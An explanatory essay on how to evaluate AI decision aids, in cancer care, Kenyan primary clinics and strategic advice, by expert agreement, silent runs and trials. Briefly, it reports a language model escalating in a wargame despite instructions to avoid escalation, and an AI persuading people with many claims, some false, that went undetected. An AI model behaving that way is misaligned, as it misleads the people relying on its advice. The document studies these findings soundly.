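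| Reference | Decision2Care | The three language models | The hospital's own care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatments on the rubric | 97.0% | 81.5% to 95.1% | No overall figure |
| Guidelines, as a language model judged them | 88.2% | 58.7% to 79.7% | 81.4% |
| Drugs the hospital gave (F1, out of 100) | 40.3 | 34.7 to 40.2 | 100, by definition |

The bottom row alone makes Decision2Care look worse than it is, because the grading model judged that the hospital's own care followed the guidelines only 81.4% of the time. A program that copied the hospital exactly would have copied its lapses too. The grading model also judged that 97.2% of Decision2Care's antibiotic decisions for appendicitis followed the guidelines, compared with only 66.0% of the hospital's. The match rule matters here as well, since counting two common blood thinners as one kind of drug raised Decision2Care's F1 from 40.3 to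 50.7.

The 81.4% has its own weakness, because the grading model received the diagnosis and the list of orders but not the rest of the patient's file. A doctor who withheld a drug for a good reason could appear to have broken the guideline. Some of the gap between the program and the hospital may therefore come from information the grader didn't have.

Bao and colleagues' rubric also has faults that come from its sources. It requires antibiotics for every patient with diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel, although a newer American guideline lets doctors treat some mild cases without them. A doctor who followed that guideline would lose marks, but Bao and colleagues kept the rule so that their results would be comparable with earlier ones. For operations, the rubric required whatever the hospital had performed, so that part of the score measures agreement with recorded care.

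The study scored treatment only for the 437 of 546 admissions that every system had diagnosed correctly. This keeps diagnostic errors from counting twice, but it leaves out the patients for whom bad treatment was most likely. The study concludes that only prospective studies can show whether patients benefit.

### What a rubric can't penalize

Penalties address the main fault of the agreement rates that IBM promoted, which counted a fatal mismatch the same as a harmless one. Rubrics also work better for cases with several good answers. Of the 240 rules that Wang and colleagues' panel wrote, 101 described something acceptable only under certain conditions, which a yes-or-no match can't express.

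But experts can only write penalties for mistakes they think of in advance. Watson chose from a fixed set of treatments, so reviewers could in principle go through all of them. A language model can invent a drug interaction or a trial result that no criterion mentions, without losing points. Specialists who read the whole answer without a checklist may notice, so it makes sense to have them read at least a sample of answers, as Wang's two surgeons did, and add a penalty whenever they find a new kind of error.

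Exact matching allows one firm conclusion, that the aid's results can differ from the experts' by at most the disagreement rate. A rubric score of 93% sets no such limit, because the missing 7% may be a forgotten warning about side effects in every answer or the wrong treatment for a few patients. Evaluators who want both this limit and a rubric score can record the recommended treatment separately and compare it with the experts' choice.

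A rubric also doesn't protect against mistakes that the experts share. Cardiologists who wrote a rubric for treating heart attack survivors in 1988 might well have given points for prescribing encainide, one of the drugs that raised the death rate in CAST.

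## Testing a decision aid by its outcomes

A rubric that experts wrote in 1988 could not have shown that encainide was killing patients, but a trial did. Outcome trials are slow and expensive, though, and a bad decision aid could hurt people during one. It makes sense to start with cheaper tests that might rule the aid out:

1. Compare its advice with guidelines and expert choices, to find gross errors.
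2. Run it silently on current patients, to find out how often it would change a decision.
3. Have blinded reviewers grade the harm in the disagreement cases, to find out whether its dissenting advice looks safe enough to try.
4. Run a trial, to find out whether patients do better.

### Screening for gross errors

Keikes and colleagues designed their protocol for programs whose reasoning nobody outside the company that makes them can inspect, and they tried it out on Watson. Testers can check each rule in an ordinary rule-based program, but the Dutch team had no rules to check, so they compared Watson with Oncoguide, software that turns the Dutch guideline into decision trees.

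The researchers listed every fact that could change the recommendation. The guideline used nine and Watson required 13, but eight were on both lists, which left 14. They then invented patients who combined these facts in different ways. Real patients would have been a poorer test, because a few hundred consecutive files contain mostly common cases, and doctors are more likely to want advice on unusual ones.

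Only 25 of the 190 invented patients received neither a red nor an orange flag for chemotherapy that the Dutch guideline did not call for. When the team repeated the comparison with the American guideline, there were no flags. Watson's advice apparently reflected American practice, so the flags alone don't show that it was wrong. The team did not assess which guideline was better.

The share of flagged cases is also a poor guide to how often Dutch doctors would have run into the problem, because the invented patients were not chosen to resemble a hospital's usual mix. These cases can show where the advice departs from accepted practice. Evaluators should add cases built around known dangers, such as the bleeding lung cancer patient in Norden's slides. Keikes and colleagues also suggest regularly rerunning the same test patients, so that doctors learn when an update has changed the advice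 for some group.

### Running the aid silently

In a silent run, the aid receives current patients' files and the evaluators record its advice without showing it to the doctors. The advice therefore can't influence the doctors' choices, as it did at the Mongolian hospital that followed Watson nearly every time. The test also uses data as ordinary staff enter it, with the usual gaps.

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built this into a tool called AI Consult. Its clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most patients without a doctor. The language model GPT-4o checks their notes for problems as they type and returns a green, yellow or red signal. An officer has to acknowledge a red alert but can ignore its advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a "shadow mode" that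 logs the signals without displaying them. Penda used this mode for officers without access to the tool, while their colleagues saw the signals.

In the silent group, which Penda used for comparison, about 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved. In the first month, the officers who could see the alerts did only slightly better, so Penda's managers knew that officers were ignoring the alerts. The managers coached these officers and showed them their own figures, and their rate fell to about 20%.

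The logged signals also made it possible to check whether red alerts corresponded to more errors. Independent physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended red for diagnosis, 35% of those that ended yellow and 21% of those that ended green. For the choice of tests, the three rates were 29%, 33% and 31%, so the color did not indicate whether the officer had ordered the right tests.

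Hiding a decision aid's alerts from clinicians during a test raises an ethical problem. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after a visit in the silent group, where the tool had logged several red alerts that the officer could not see. Korom and colleagues judged the death potentially preventable. Anyone planning a silent run should decide beforehand which alerts are serious enough to be shown to the clinician.

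### Grading the harm

A silent run produces cases in which the aid and the clinician chose different plans for the same patient. Reviewers who don't know which plan came from the aid can then judge how much harm each would do.

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, did this unusually carefully at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker examined each patient, wrote a plan, received feedback from a language model, and wrote a revised plan. Neither plan was used to treat the patient. A physician then examined the same patient from scratch and provided the treatment. The physician also graded the health worker's two plans in random order, estimating how much healthy life the patient would have lost if the clinic had followed each plan instead of the physician's own. The grading scale had reference points for typical mistakes,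 based on published estimates of the harm illnesses cause and the effects of treatment.

The health workers said the feedback helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. The physicians saw little improvement. Academic physicians also graded the plans for a subset of 59 patients, but only from the written notes.

| Who graded the plans | Patients | Plans with an error before feedback | Plans with an error after feedback |
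|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians who had examined the patient | 450 | 64% | 63% |
| The same physicians, subset | 59 | 93% | 90% |
| Academic physicians reading the notes | 59 | 63% | 48% |

The subset is not typical because the researchers chose patients for whom the examining physician had found a large loss or a large change between plans. But both groups of reviewers graded the same plans, and only those who had not met the patients saw a clear benefit.

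Abaluck and colleagues traced much of the gap to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. They suggest that the academics may have known more about the long-term risks, or that the examining physicians may have had good reason to doubt that more aggressive treatment would work for these patients. Laboratory tests partly support the examining physicians. After the feedback, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anemia and urinary infections. The number of missed cases did not fall significantly for any of the three conditions.

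Reviewers who see only the notes can't tell whether the health worker overlooked something, and a language model is very good at making notes look complete. Where possible, at least some reviewers should examine the patients themselves.

Estimates of harm can have a wide margin of error even when the graders are good. The examining physicians estimated an average loss of 1,018 hours of healthy life, about six weeks, under the unassisted plans. The feedback reduced this by an estimated 147 hours, but the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 840 hours to an increase of about 545. A few severe cases dominate the average, as they do in a trial. Harm grading is better for finding advice that is too dangerous to try than for measuring a modest benefit. It also relies on the graders' beliefs about treatment, which may be wrong.

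### Why disagreement cases carry the information

Suppose doctors treat half of a trial's patients by their own judgment and the other half by the aid's advice. If the aid and the doctors would choose the same treatment for 93% of patients, then 93% of each half receive the treatment they would have received in the other half. These patients can't contribute to a difference between the groups, but some will die and others will survive, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

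A common rule of thumb for the number of patients needed in each arm, or group, of a trial is

n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the share of patients who survive and d is the difference in survival the trial should be able to detect. (In the earlier bound, d stood for the disagreement rate.) The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 15.7, rounded up. This factor gives the trial an 80% chance of finding a real difference of size d at the usual 5% significance level. Because the formula divides by d squared, detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many patients.

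If 80% of patients survive, and the aid's treatment would raise survival by ten percentage points (a large benefit) in the 7% of cases where there is disagreement, the gain over all patients is 0.07 × 10 = 0.7 percentage points. A trial of all patients would need 16 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.007², or about 52,000 patients per arm.

Evaluators can instead randomize only the disagreement cases. The doctors first record their choice for each patient, and then the evaluators run the aid. If the two choices match, the patient receives that treatment. If they differ, the evaluators randomly assign one of the two treatments. The difference to detect is now the full ten points, so the trial needs 16 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1², or 256 patients per arm. Finding 512 disagreement cases at a rate of 7% means screening about 7,300 patients, compared with 104,000 across both arms of the larger trial.

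| Exact agreement rate | Gain over all patients | Trial of all patients, per arm | Trial of disagreement cases, per arm | Patients to screen for disagreement cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 points | 1,024 | 256 | 1,024 |
| 80% | 2 points | 6,400 | 256 | 2,560 |
| 93% | 0.7 points | about 52,000 | 256 | about 7,300 |
| 99% | 0.1 points | 2,560,000 | 256 | 51,200 |

The higher the agreement rate, the more the trial saves by leaving out cases where the aid and the expert agree. Screening is also much cheaper than following patients for years, since it only requires recording a decision and running the program.

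These numbers depend on guesses. Patients in disagreement cases may well be sicker than the rest. If only 57% of them survive, as in the earlier example (40 of 70), the trial would need 392 patients per arm and would have to screen about 11,200. The ten-point gain is the most important guess. If the gain were five points, every number in the last three columns would be four times as large.

A trial of disagreement cases also tests something narrower than a trial of all patients. It compares the aid's treatments with the doctors', but doctors who use the aid will not always follow it. If they accepted its dissenting advice half the time, regardless of its quality, the gain over all patients would be only 0.35 points, and a trial of giving doctors access to the aid would need about 209,000 patients per arm. It makes sense to test the quality of the dissenting advice first, because if it isn't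 good, there is no reason to persuade doctors to take it.

Some disagreement cases should not go into the trial. For example, no doctor should let chance decide whether a bleeding patient receives bevacizumab. The harm grading helps identify such cases. The trial also cannot detect mistakes that the aid and the doctors share, because those produce no disagreement to randomize.

### MINDACT

A European breast cancer trial called MINDACT used this design for the choice facing the woman in the first section, whether to add chemotherapy to hormone tablets. It tested MammaPrint, a laboratory test that measures the activity of 70 genes in the tumor and classifies the risk that the cancer will spread as low or high. Doctors could already estimate this risk from ordinary clinical facts and the tumor's appearance. *70-Gene Signature as an Aid to Treatment Decisions in Early-Stage Breast Cancer*, the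 trial's main paper, reports that the researchers made this estimate with a modified version of a program called Adjuvant! Online.

The researchers enrolled 6,693 women in nine countries between 2007 and 2011 and classified each woman's risk by both methods. Women at low risk on both had no chemotherapy, and women at high risk on both had it. *Gene expression profiling tests to guide adjuvant chemotherapy decisions*, a 2025 review, explains that when the two methods disagreed, the researchers randomly assigned the woman to have chemotherapy or not.

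The most important group was the 1,550 women with high clinical risk and low genetic risk. Doctors would normally have given them chemotherapy, but the gene test suggested that they could do without it. The researchers had decided in advance that the trial would succeed if, among the women in this group who had no chemotherapy, the share alive after five years without the cancer spreading to distant organs was clearly above 92%. *Multigene signatures for early breast cancer in clinical practice* reports that the share was 94.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 92.5% to 96.2%, so the trial met its goal.

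That goal did not depend on the randomization, because it concerned only women who did not have chemotherapy. In the randomized comparison, women who had chemotherapy did 1.5 percentage points better, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Beyond Chemotherapies*, a review of breast cancer treatments, concludes that about 46% of women at high clinical risk might not need chemotherapy.

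The rule of thumb is a reason for more caution. With about 775 women per arm and 95% of them free of distant spread, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about three points. Detecting a difference of 1.5 points would have required about 3,400 women per arm. *The PROMISe to increase precision in adjuvant therapy for early breast cancer* acknowledges that the comparison was too small to settle the matter. It weighs the 1.5 points against the harm of chemotherapy, which causes severe heart failure in about 0.5% of patients and acute leukemia in another 0.5%. A woman can reasonably decide either way on those figures, which she didn't have before MINDACT.

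After a longer follow-up of eight years, chemotherapy had a significant benefit of 5.0 points for women aged 50 or under and none for older women. The gene test's advice to skip chemotherapy was probably bad for the younger women, but the average had hidden this. Any trial of disagreement cases can have this problem, because the aid may be right about some kinds of patient and wrong about others.

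Even so, MINDACT was far more efficient than a trial that randomly assigned every woman to treatment by clinical risk or by the gene test. The 1,550 women were 23% of the total, so a difference of 1.5 percentage points among them would be about 0.35 points across all the women. If 95% of all the women stayed free of distant spread, detecting that difference would take about 63,000 women per arm.

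The design worked because the choice was binary and both methods gave an answer for every woman. Watson often listed several treatments, so researchers running a trial of the cases where it disagreed with experts would first have to decide which treatment counts as its advice.

### Trials in Kenyan clinics

Two large studies of Penda's tool measured both what clinical officers did and what happened to their patients. In the 2025 study, Penda randomly gave half of its officers access. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits across 15 clinics, and 108 physicians graded the notes of 5,666 of them without knowing which officers had the tool. Officers with access made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error in every 14 visits.

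When Penda phoned the patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose officers had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance. Detecting a gap of half a percentage point at these rates would take about 25,000 patients in each group, but Penda got answers from fewer than 8,000 in each because about 60% did not respond.

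Patients' reports may also be a poor measure of their care. Patients given medicine the graders judged unsuitable were *less* likely to seek help elsewhere (7.9%) than those given only suitable medicine (12.3%). People who expect antibiotics may look for them elsewhere if an officer rightly refuses.

The process measures have weaknesses too. Two physicians who graded the same visit often disagreed on whether there was an error, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29. The officers who had the tool also wrote longer notes, and the graders saw only the notes. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, and several of its staff helped write the paper.

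Better evidence on outcomes comes from a later trial of the tool, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). The trial ran from April to July 2025, randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics, enrolled 9,691 patients and lost touch with only about 1% of them. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Physicians who did not know which group a patient was in decided which events counted. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and most of its authors worked outside Penda. But three were Penda staff who had also helped write the 2025 study, and two of those three hold stock options in the company.

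Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the group with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without it (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, with a confidence interval from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That sentence does not mention that the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

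The adjustment makes sense because the groups were very uneven within clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, and another had 90 and 585. If the clinics with more patients in the tool's group also had more failures for other reasons, the raw figures would make the tool look worse than it is. But the estimate changed direction after adjustment and its interval includes the possibility of no effect, so it is weak evidence of benefit.

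The notes did improve. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that the treatment plan was appropriate were 1.7 times higher with the tool. However, the software let officers copy its suggestions into their notes, so part of the improvement may be in the writing. The team found no evidence of better diagnosis or treatment for the specific conditions it checked, including high blood pressure, malnutrition and fever treated with antibiotics. Similarly, in Nigeria, the plans looked better on paper than they did to the physicians who had met the patients.

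The panel also graded 1,000 red alerts. It considered 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 40 neutral and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases and partly in 573. The panel thought the officers' response was justified in only 284 of the 1,000, so the human check on the tool was not working very well either.

The trial's result was uncertain mainly because the outcomes were rare. Agweyu and colleagues had planned to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, which would be a remarkable effect for a tool. Their best estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. By the rule of thumb, detecting a fall of that size, from 2.0% to 1.5%, would take about 11,000 patients per arm, or 16,500 after allowing for the tendency of patients of the same officer to have similar results. Deaths and hospital stays are rarer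 still. The team considered enlarging the trial to study them, but decided against it after learning that it would need more than 100,000 patients.

Randomizing only the disagreement cases would have helped less here than in the cancer example. Nearly half the visits in the 2025 study's silent group produced a red alert at the first check, so leaving out the rest would reduce the number of patients by only about half. Officers also learn from the alerts, so an officer who sees them for some patients will treat the others differently. The design leaves out patients whose treatment would not change, but it can't make bad outcomes more common.

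### When agreement is enough

The value of a trial depends on how many patients its result would affect. If a hospital treats 500 cancer patients a year and its aid agrees exactly with experts on 93% of them, they will disagree on 35 patients a year. If following the aid's advice raised survival by ten points in those cases, it would save three or four lives a year. But the hospital would need about 15 years to screen 7,300 patients for the trial, and the aid would be obsolete long before then.

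Two hundred such hospitals using the same aid would treat 100,000 patients a year, and following its dissenting advice would save 700 of them. The hospitals could screen 7,300 patients in a month if everyone took part. The trial is a bad investment for one hospital but an excellent one for the company or the health service, so a buyer can fairly expect the seller to have run it.

Agreement with experts is enough when nobody claims that the aid improves treatment. If specialists want an aid to prepare routine cases for their tumor board, it has to recommend exactly what they would choose in almost every case, and its other recommendations must not be dangerous. A silent run and a review of the cases where it disagrees with them can establish both well enough, because the specialists still make the decisions. They expect the aid to save time, which they can measure directly in a few weeks.

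A new trial is also unnecessary when earlier trials have compared the two treatments in dispute. If the aid and the doctors differ mainly because one prefers drug A and the other drug B, those trials largely show which recommendation is better. Tian and colleagues could have used such evidence to judge whether Watson's missing drug combination mattered.

The hardest tools to judge are cheap ones with a small possible benefit, like AI Consult. It costs about four cents per patient, and Agweyu and colleagues found, in an analysis they had not planned in advance, that spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient. Penda could reasonably keep using the tool without proof that it saves lives. But the trial was also too small to rule out rare harm, and the low cost would not justify using the tool if it occasionally led an officer to abandon the right treatment. Penda already collects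 safety reports and can run the tool silently, so it can keep looking for such cases at little expense.

Agreement studies become useful again when the maker updates an aid that has succeeded in a trial. The evaluators can run both versions on the same recent patients and count how often the advice differs. If it differs for 2% of patients, average survival can change by at most two percentage points, and reviewers can examine those few cases for harm. If it differs for 20%, the trial's result is much weaker evidence about the new version, and the evaluators can run a new randomized trial on the cases where the versions disagree.

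## Rating strategic advice from AI by expert agreement

Two hundred hospitals can test a cancer aid together because they treat 100,000 broadly similar patients a year. Companies deciding whether to enter a foreign market, governments responding to a naval crisis and laboratories choosing which research to fund don't have that many similar cases. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) describes strategic decisions as commitments of resources and courses of action that shape long-term performance. Such decisions are hard to reverse, and feedback on them is slow and noisy. Language models now give strategic advice, meaning recommendations about these decisions, to anyone who asks. Evaluators have mostly graded this advice as they graded Watson's, by comparing it with the choices of experts.

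### National security experts in a wargame

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared three OpenAI models, all since superseded, with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts formed 48 teams and advised the American president on a standoff between a carrier group and a large number of Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan. They first recommended a response and set rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams responded to China's reaction. They could choose among 21 actions over the two moves. Each model played 80 simulated games.

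The researchers compared how often the experts and each model chose each action. They found no statistically significant difference on 16 of the 21 actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, and described the overall agreement as considerable.

Finding no difference between experts and a model is weak evidence that they match, because differences are harder to detect with little data. A study with half as many teams would probably have reported more agreement. Experts and a model can also choose an action equally often but in different circumstances. The count of matching actions also gave every action the same weight. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on the most actions, but it was also the most confrontational of the three models and the most likely to fire on the Chinese vessels. When the researchers gave it the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, it fired more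 often.

The count did not reflect other differences. After trying to calm the crisis in the first move, human teams turned aggressive in the second move 65% of the time, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o did so about 85% of the time. Telling the models that every player was a strict pacifist, or an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change their choices.

The prompts told the models to simulate a team of human players, not to give the best advice they could. Agreement is the right way to measure imitation but a much weaker way to judge advice, particularly in this game, which its designers built so that no action was best. The choices in the first move also had no effect on the second, so nobody could learn whose choices would have led to a better outcome. Lamparth and colleagues urged decision-makers to be cautious about using language models in place of human advice.

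### Business ideas and the money they raised

*Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) found a correlation of 0.52 between GPT-3.5's scores for startup strategies and those of expert judges. *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions* (Doshi, Bell and colleagues, 2025) tested a larger set of language models. The study paired business models within industries, using 60 written by an AI and 60 from a competition, and asked the language models and human experts which of each pair was more likely to succeed.

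Single language models were unreliable. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making* reports that when researchers swapped the order of the two options, the most consistent model gave the same answer 80.9% of the time and the least consistent only 29.9%. Random choices would match half the time, so the least consistent model must often have chosen by position.

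Pooling many answers from many models worked better, producing a ranking that had a correlation of about 0.67 with the experts' in both sets. But it picked the same best business as the experts in only five of ten industries in one set and four of ten in the other. With six businesses per industry, random picks would match in one or two. The study had no data on how the businesses performed, and the 60 that the AI wrote never existed, so nobody can say whose picks were better.

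Felipe Csaszar, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, later pointed out with two colleagues that without known outcomes, high agreement could reflect shared biases. Their draft paper, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), therefore used 30 technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a site where the public pledges money for proposed products. Twenty language models compared every project with every other. A group of 346 managers did the same between them, each judging a few pairs, and three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on camera without using any technology. The team published the predictions before the fundraising ended.

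| Who made the ranking | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five projects' money captured by own top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (the best model) | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers, pooled | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |

The paper's introduction gives the best investor's pair accuracy as roughly 60%, but 67% fits the correlation better.

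The correlations between the investors and the top models ranged from about 0.2 to 0.58, and the investors agreed with one another no more closely. Grading the models by agreement with these investors would have given the most accurate forecasters mediocre scores.

The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The sample was only 30 projects, and the gap between Gemini and the best investor just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.063). GPT-5 wrote the 500-word summaries that everyone worked from, which may have favored the models. A second round with 26 projects gave similar results for the models but included no people. Raising money for a few weeks is also not the same as building a successful company. In *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, Smelser (2026) quotes Csaszar as saying that the team doesn't claim strategy's "chess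 moment" has arrived.

### Professional work, graded blind

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested a much wider range of work. Professionals in 44 occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, turned their own work into tasks. One task close to strategy asked investment bankers to map the competitors in the last-mile delivery industry, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans in a wide range*. Other professionals from the same occupation then ranked unlabelled work by the human and the models, spending more than an hour on each comparison. On the 220 tasks OpenAI released, they rated 47.6% of the work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, as good as or better than the professional's.

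This design improves on counting matches because graders can prefer the AI's work to the professional's, as the Bangkok panel could when it compared Watson's treatments with the hospital's. But the experts in this study agreed with one another on only 71% of the comparisons, and the blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models used many dashes and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

Presentation mattered a lot. GPT-5 was best at following instructions and getting calculations right, but Claude was best at layout and won overall. When the team gave GPT-5 a prompt to check its work more carefully, much of which concerned formatting, its win rate rose by five percentage points. A client may reasonably want a clear report, but good slides don't make a recommendation to enter the delivery business sound.

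OpenAI also gave the models all the context they needed, and the models did worse when given less. In practice, much of a strategist's work is finding out which question to ask.

Newer tests give very different scores for similar kinds of work. The best model scored 65.9% on *ProfBench* (2025), which uses rubrics that experts wrote for business and scientific tasks. The best score on *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, November 2026), which covers fields such as finance, law and chip design, was only 12%. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points lower than OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol on its version of GDPval, although Astra did better on a test of business workflows. A gap of that size means that Sol would win about 56% of direct comparisons. None of these figures measures how often a client who followed the advice would do well.

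### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Each step in the argument from agreement to benefit is harder to establish for strategic advice than for cancer treatment.

Even a match is hard to define. A tumor board chooses from a short list of treatments, but strategic advice is more open-ended. If the experts recommend entering the Indian market and the AI recommends a small trial there with a local partner, one evaluator may count a match and another a disagreement. Even when the main recommendations are the same, they may differ on timing or price in a way that decides the result.

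It is also unclear which future cases a score applies to. A hospital knows that its next patient with early breast cancer will resemble earlier ones, but a government's next crisis may resemble none of those in the test. For example, Allen and McDonald had 34 language models play Back Bay Battery, a business-school simulation in which the player divides a research budget between an established battery technology and a new one over eight rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won the Kickstarter tournament, and GPT-5 both scored below the average of 249 MBA students who had played earlier. The tournament and the simulation are both meant to measure strategic judgment, but a buyer who had seen the results of only one would have been badly misled about how the models would do on the other.

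The models' scores in the simulation also depended on the choice of goals. Allen and McDonald combined total profit, total revenue and final revenue from the new technology into one score. The newest models made high profits but scored badly because they neglected the new technology. An owner who wanted cash soon might have preferred their decisions. Cancer patients also disagree about goals, since some would trade months of life for fewer side effects, but nearly all want to live longer, whereas a cabinet may disagree about whether avoiding war matters more than keeping an ally.

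Advice can also change the situation it is about. The bound on how far an aid's results can differ from the experts' assumes that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, but companies in a market do affect each other. If the same model tells five companies to enter the same market, the advice may be bad because they all took it. Unlike Kickstarter backers, rivals and foreign governments respond to a move. The bound also matters less when one decision, such as going to war, can outweigh all the others.

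Finally, experts belong to schools of thought, and there is rarely a trial to settle which is right. Some strategy scholars hold that good strategy comes from new theories of how a market works, and that a model trained on existing text can't supply them. Others trust patterns in past cases. A panel from one school will tend to mark down advice from the other. The wargame's experts were of many nationalities, but as a group they leaned toward the American perspective, so a model whose advice resembled a Japanese or Indonesian official's would have lost marks.

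### How well experts foresee events

Csaszar and colleagues cite Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasts, published in 2005, for the finding that even seasoned experts often do no better than chance. In their own study, at least one of the three investors produced a ranking that was statistically indistinguishable from chance.

The best defense of experts is that advising is somewhat different from forecasting. An admiral who can't predict whether a war will break out may still know that the fleet lacks the fuel for a blockade. Later tournaments have also shown that some people consistently forecast better than others, and teamwork and careful updating seem to help. Evaluators should therefore choose a panel by its forecasting record rather than its job titles. In the Kickstarter study, the three investors had similar credentials but very different results.

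Inaccurate experts make poor graders, and we can work out how poor. For decisions with two options, suppose that the adviser is right with probability a and the experts with probability p, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The formula for the agreement rate given earlier can then be rewritten as

agreement rate = 0.5 + 2 × (a − 0.5) × (p − 0.5)

If the experts are no better than chance, p is 0.5 and every adviser scores 50%. With Gemini's 79% and the best investor's 67%, the expected agreement is about 60%. With the worst investor's 52%, it is about 51%, so Gemini, the best model in the tournament, would appear to do little better than chance, while a model that copied that investor would score 100%.

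### How many decisions it takes

Outcomes would be a better measure than expert agreement if there were enough of them. An adviser who is right 70% of the time is much better for a client who follows the advice than one who is right 60% of the time. But detecting that difference would take about 360 decisions with known results for each adviser, by the rule of thumb for the size of a trial (16 × 0.65 × 0.35 / 0.1²). A company that makes four major decisions a year would need about 90 years to make that many.

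Giving both advisers the same 360 decisions halves the total number needed. If they disagree on only 20% of the decisions, about 160 are enough, because the decisions they agree on can't show which adviser is better. One company would still take 40 years to make that many decisions. The comparison also assumes that someone can tell afterwards whether each piece of advice was right, which is usually impossible because no one sees how the untaken option would have turned out.

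Using expert ratings removes the wait for outcomes but takes more cases. The table shows how many decisions the same rule requires when expert choices replace outcomes.

| How often the experts are right | Agreement with the 70% adviser | Agreement with the 60% adviser | Decisions needed for each adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 70% | 60% | about 360 |
| 90% | 66% | 58% | about 590 |
| 80% | 62% | 56% | about 1,100 |
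| 70% | 58% | 54% | about 2,500 |
| 60% | 54% | 52% | about 10,000 |

Experts can rate invented cases, so evaluators could in principle collect as many ratings as the table calls for. If the experts are right at least 80% of the time, that may be worth the money. If they are right 60% of the time and spend an hour on each case, evaluating each adviser would take about five years of an expert's working time. The table is also optimistic, because it assumes that the advisers' mistakes are unrelated to the experts'. A language model has learned from what experts wrote, so it probably shares some of their errors, and those shared errors raise its score. The worse adviser may then score higher, and collecting more ratings would only make the evaluators more confident in the wrong answer.

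### When experts change their minds

A model that gives better strategic advice than the experts loses points when it disagrees with them, as a better cancer aid would. One remedy is to show the experts the model's reasoning and ask them again. If they change their minds, the disagreement may have been their mistake.

The trouble is that a model may be able to persuade people whether or not it is right. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people recruited online. In one of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped pick the topics and had spent about eight paid hours preparing. They moved opinion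 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did.

The AI seems to have outperformed the debaters by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to think their partner had made things up.

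These participants were members of the public, and the experts in the study did the persuading. An admiral reading about blockades would surely catch errors that a layperson misses, but knowledge gave participants limited protection. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. An expert who is persuaded during a review may no longer agree when the decision is made.

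Persuading experts is evidence that advice is good only if good advice persuades them more often than bad advice does. For example, if half of the model's recommendations that experts initially disagree with are good, and experts come to accept 60% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones, then a recommendation they come to accept has a 60% chance of being good. That is only a little better than the 50% chance without consulting them.

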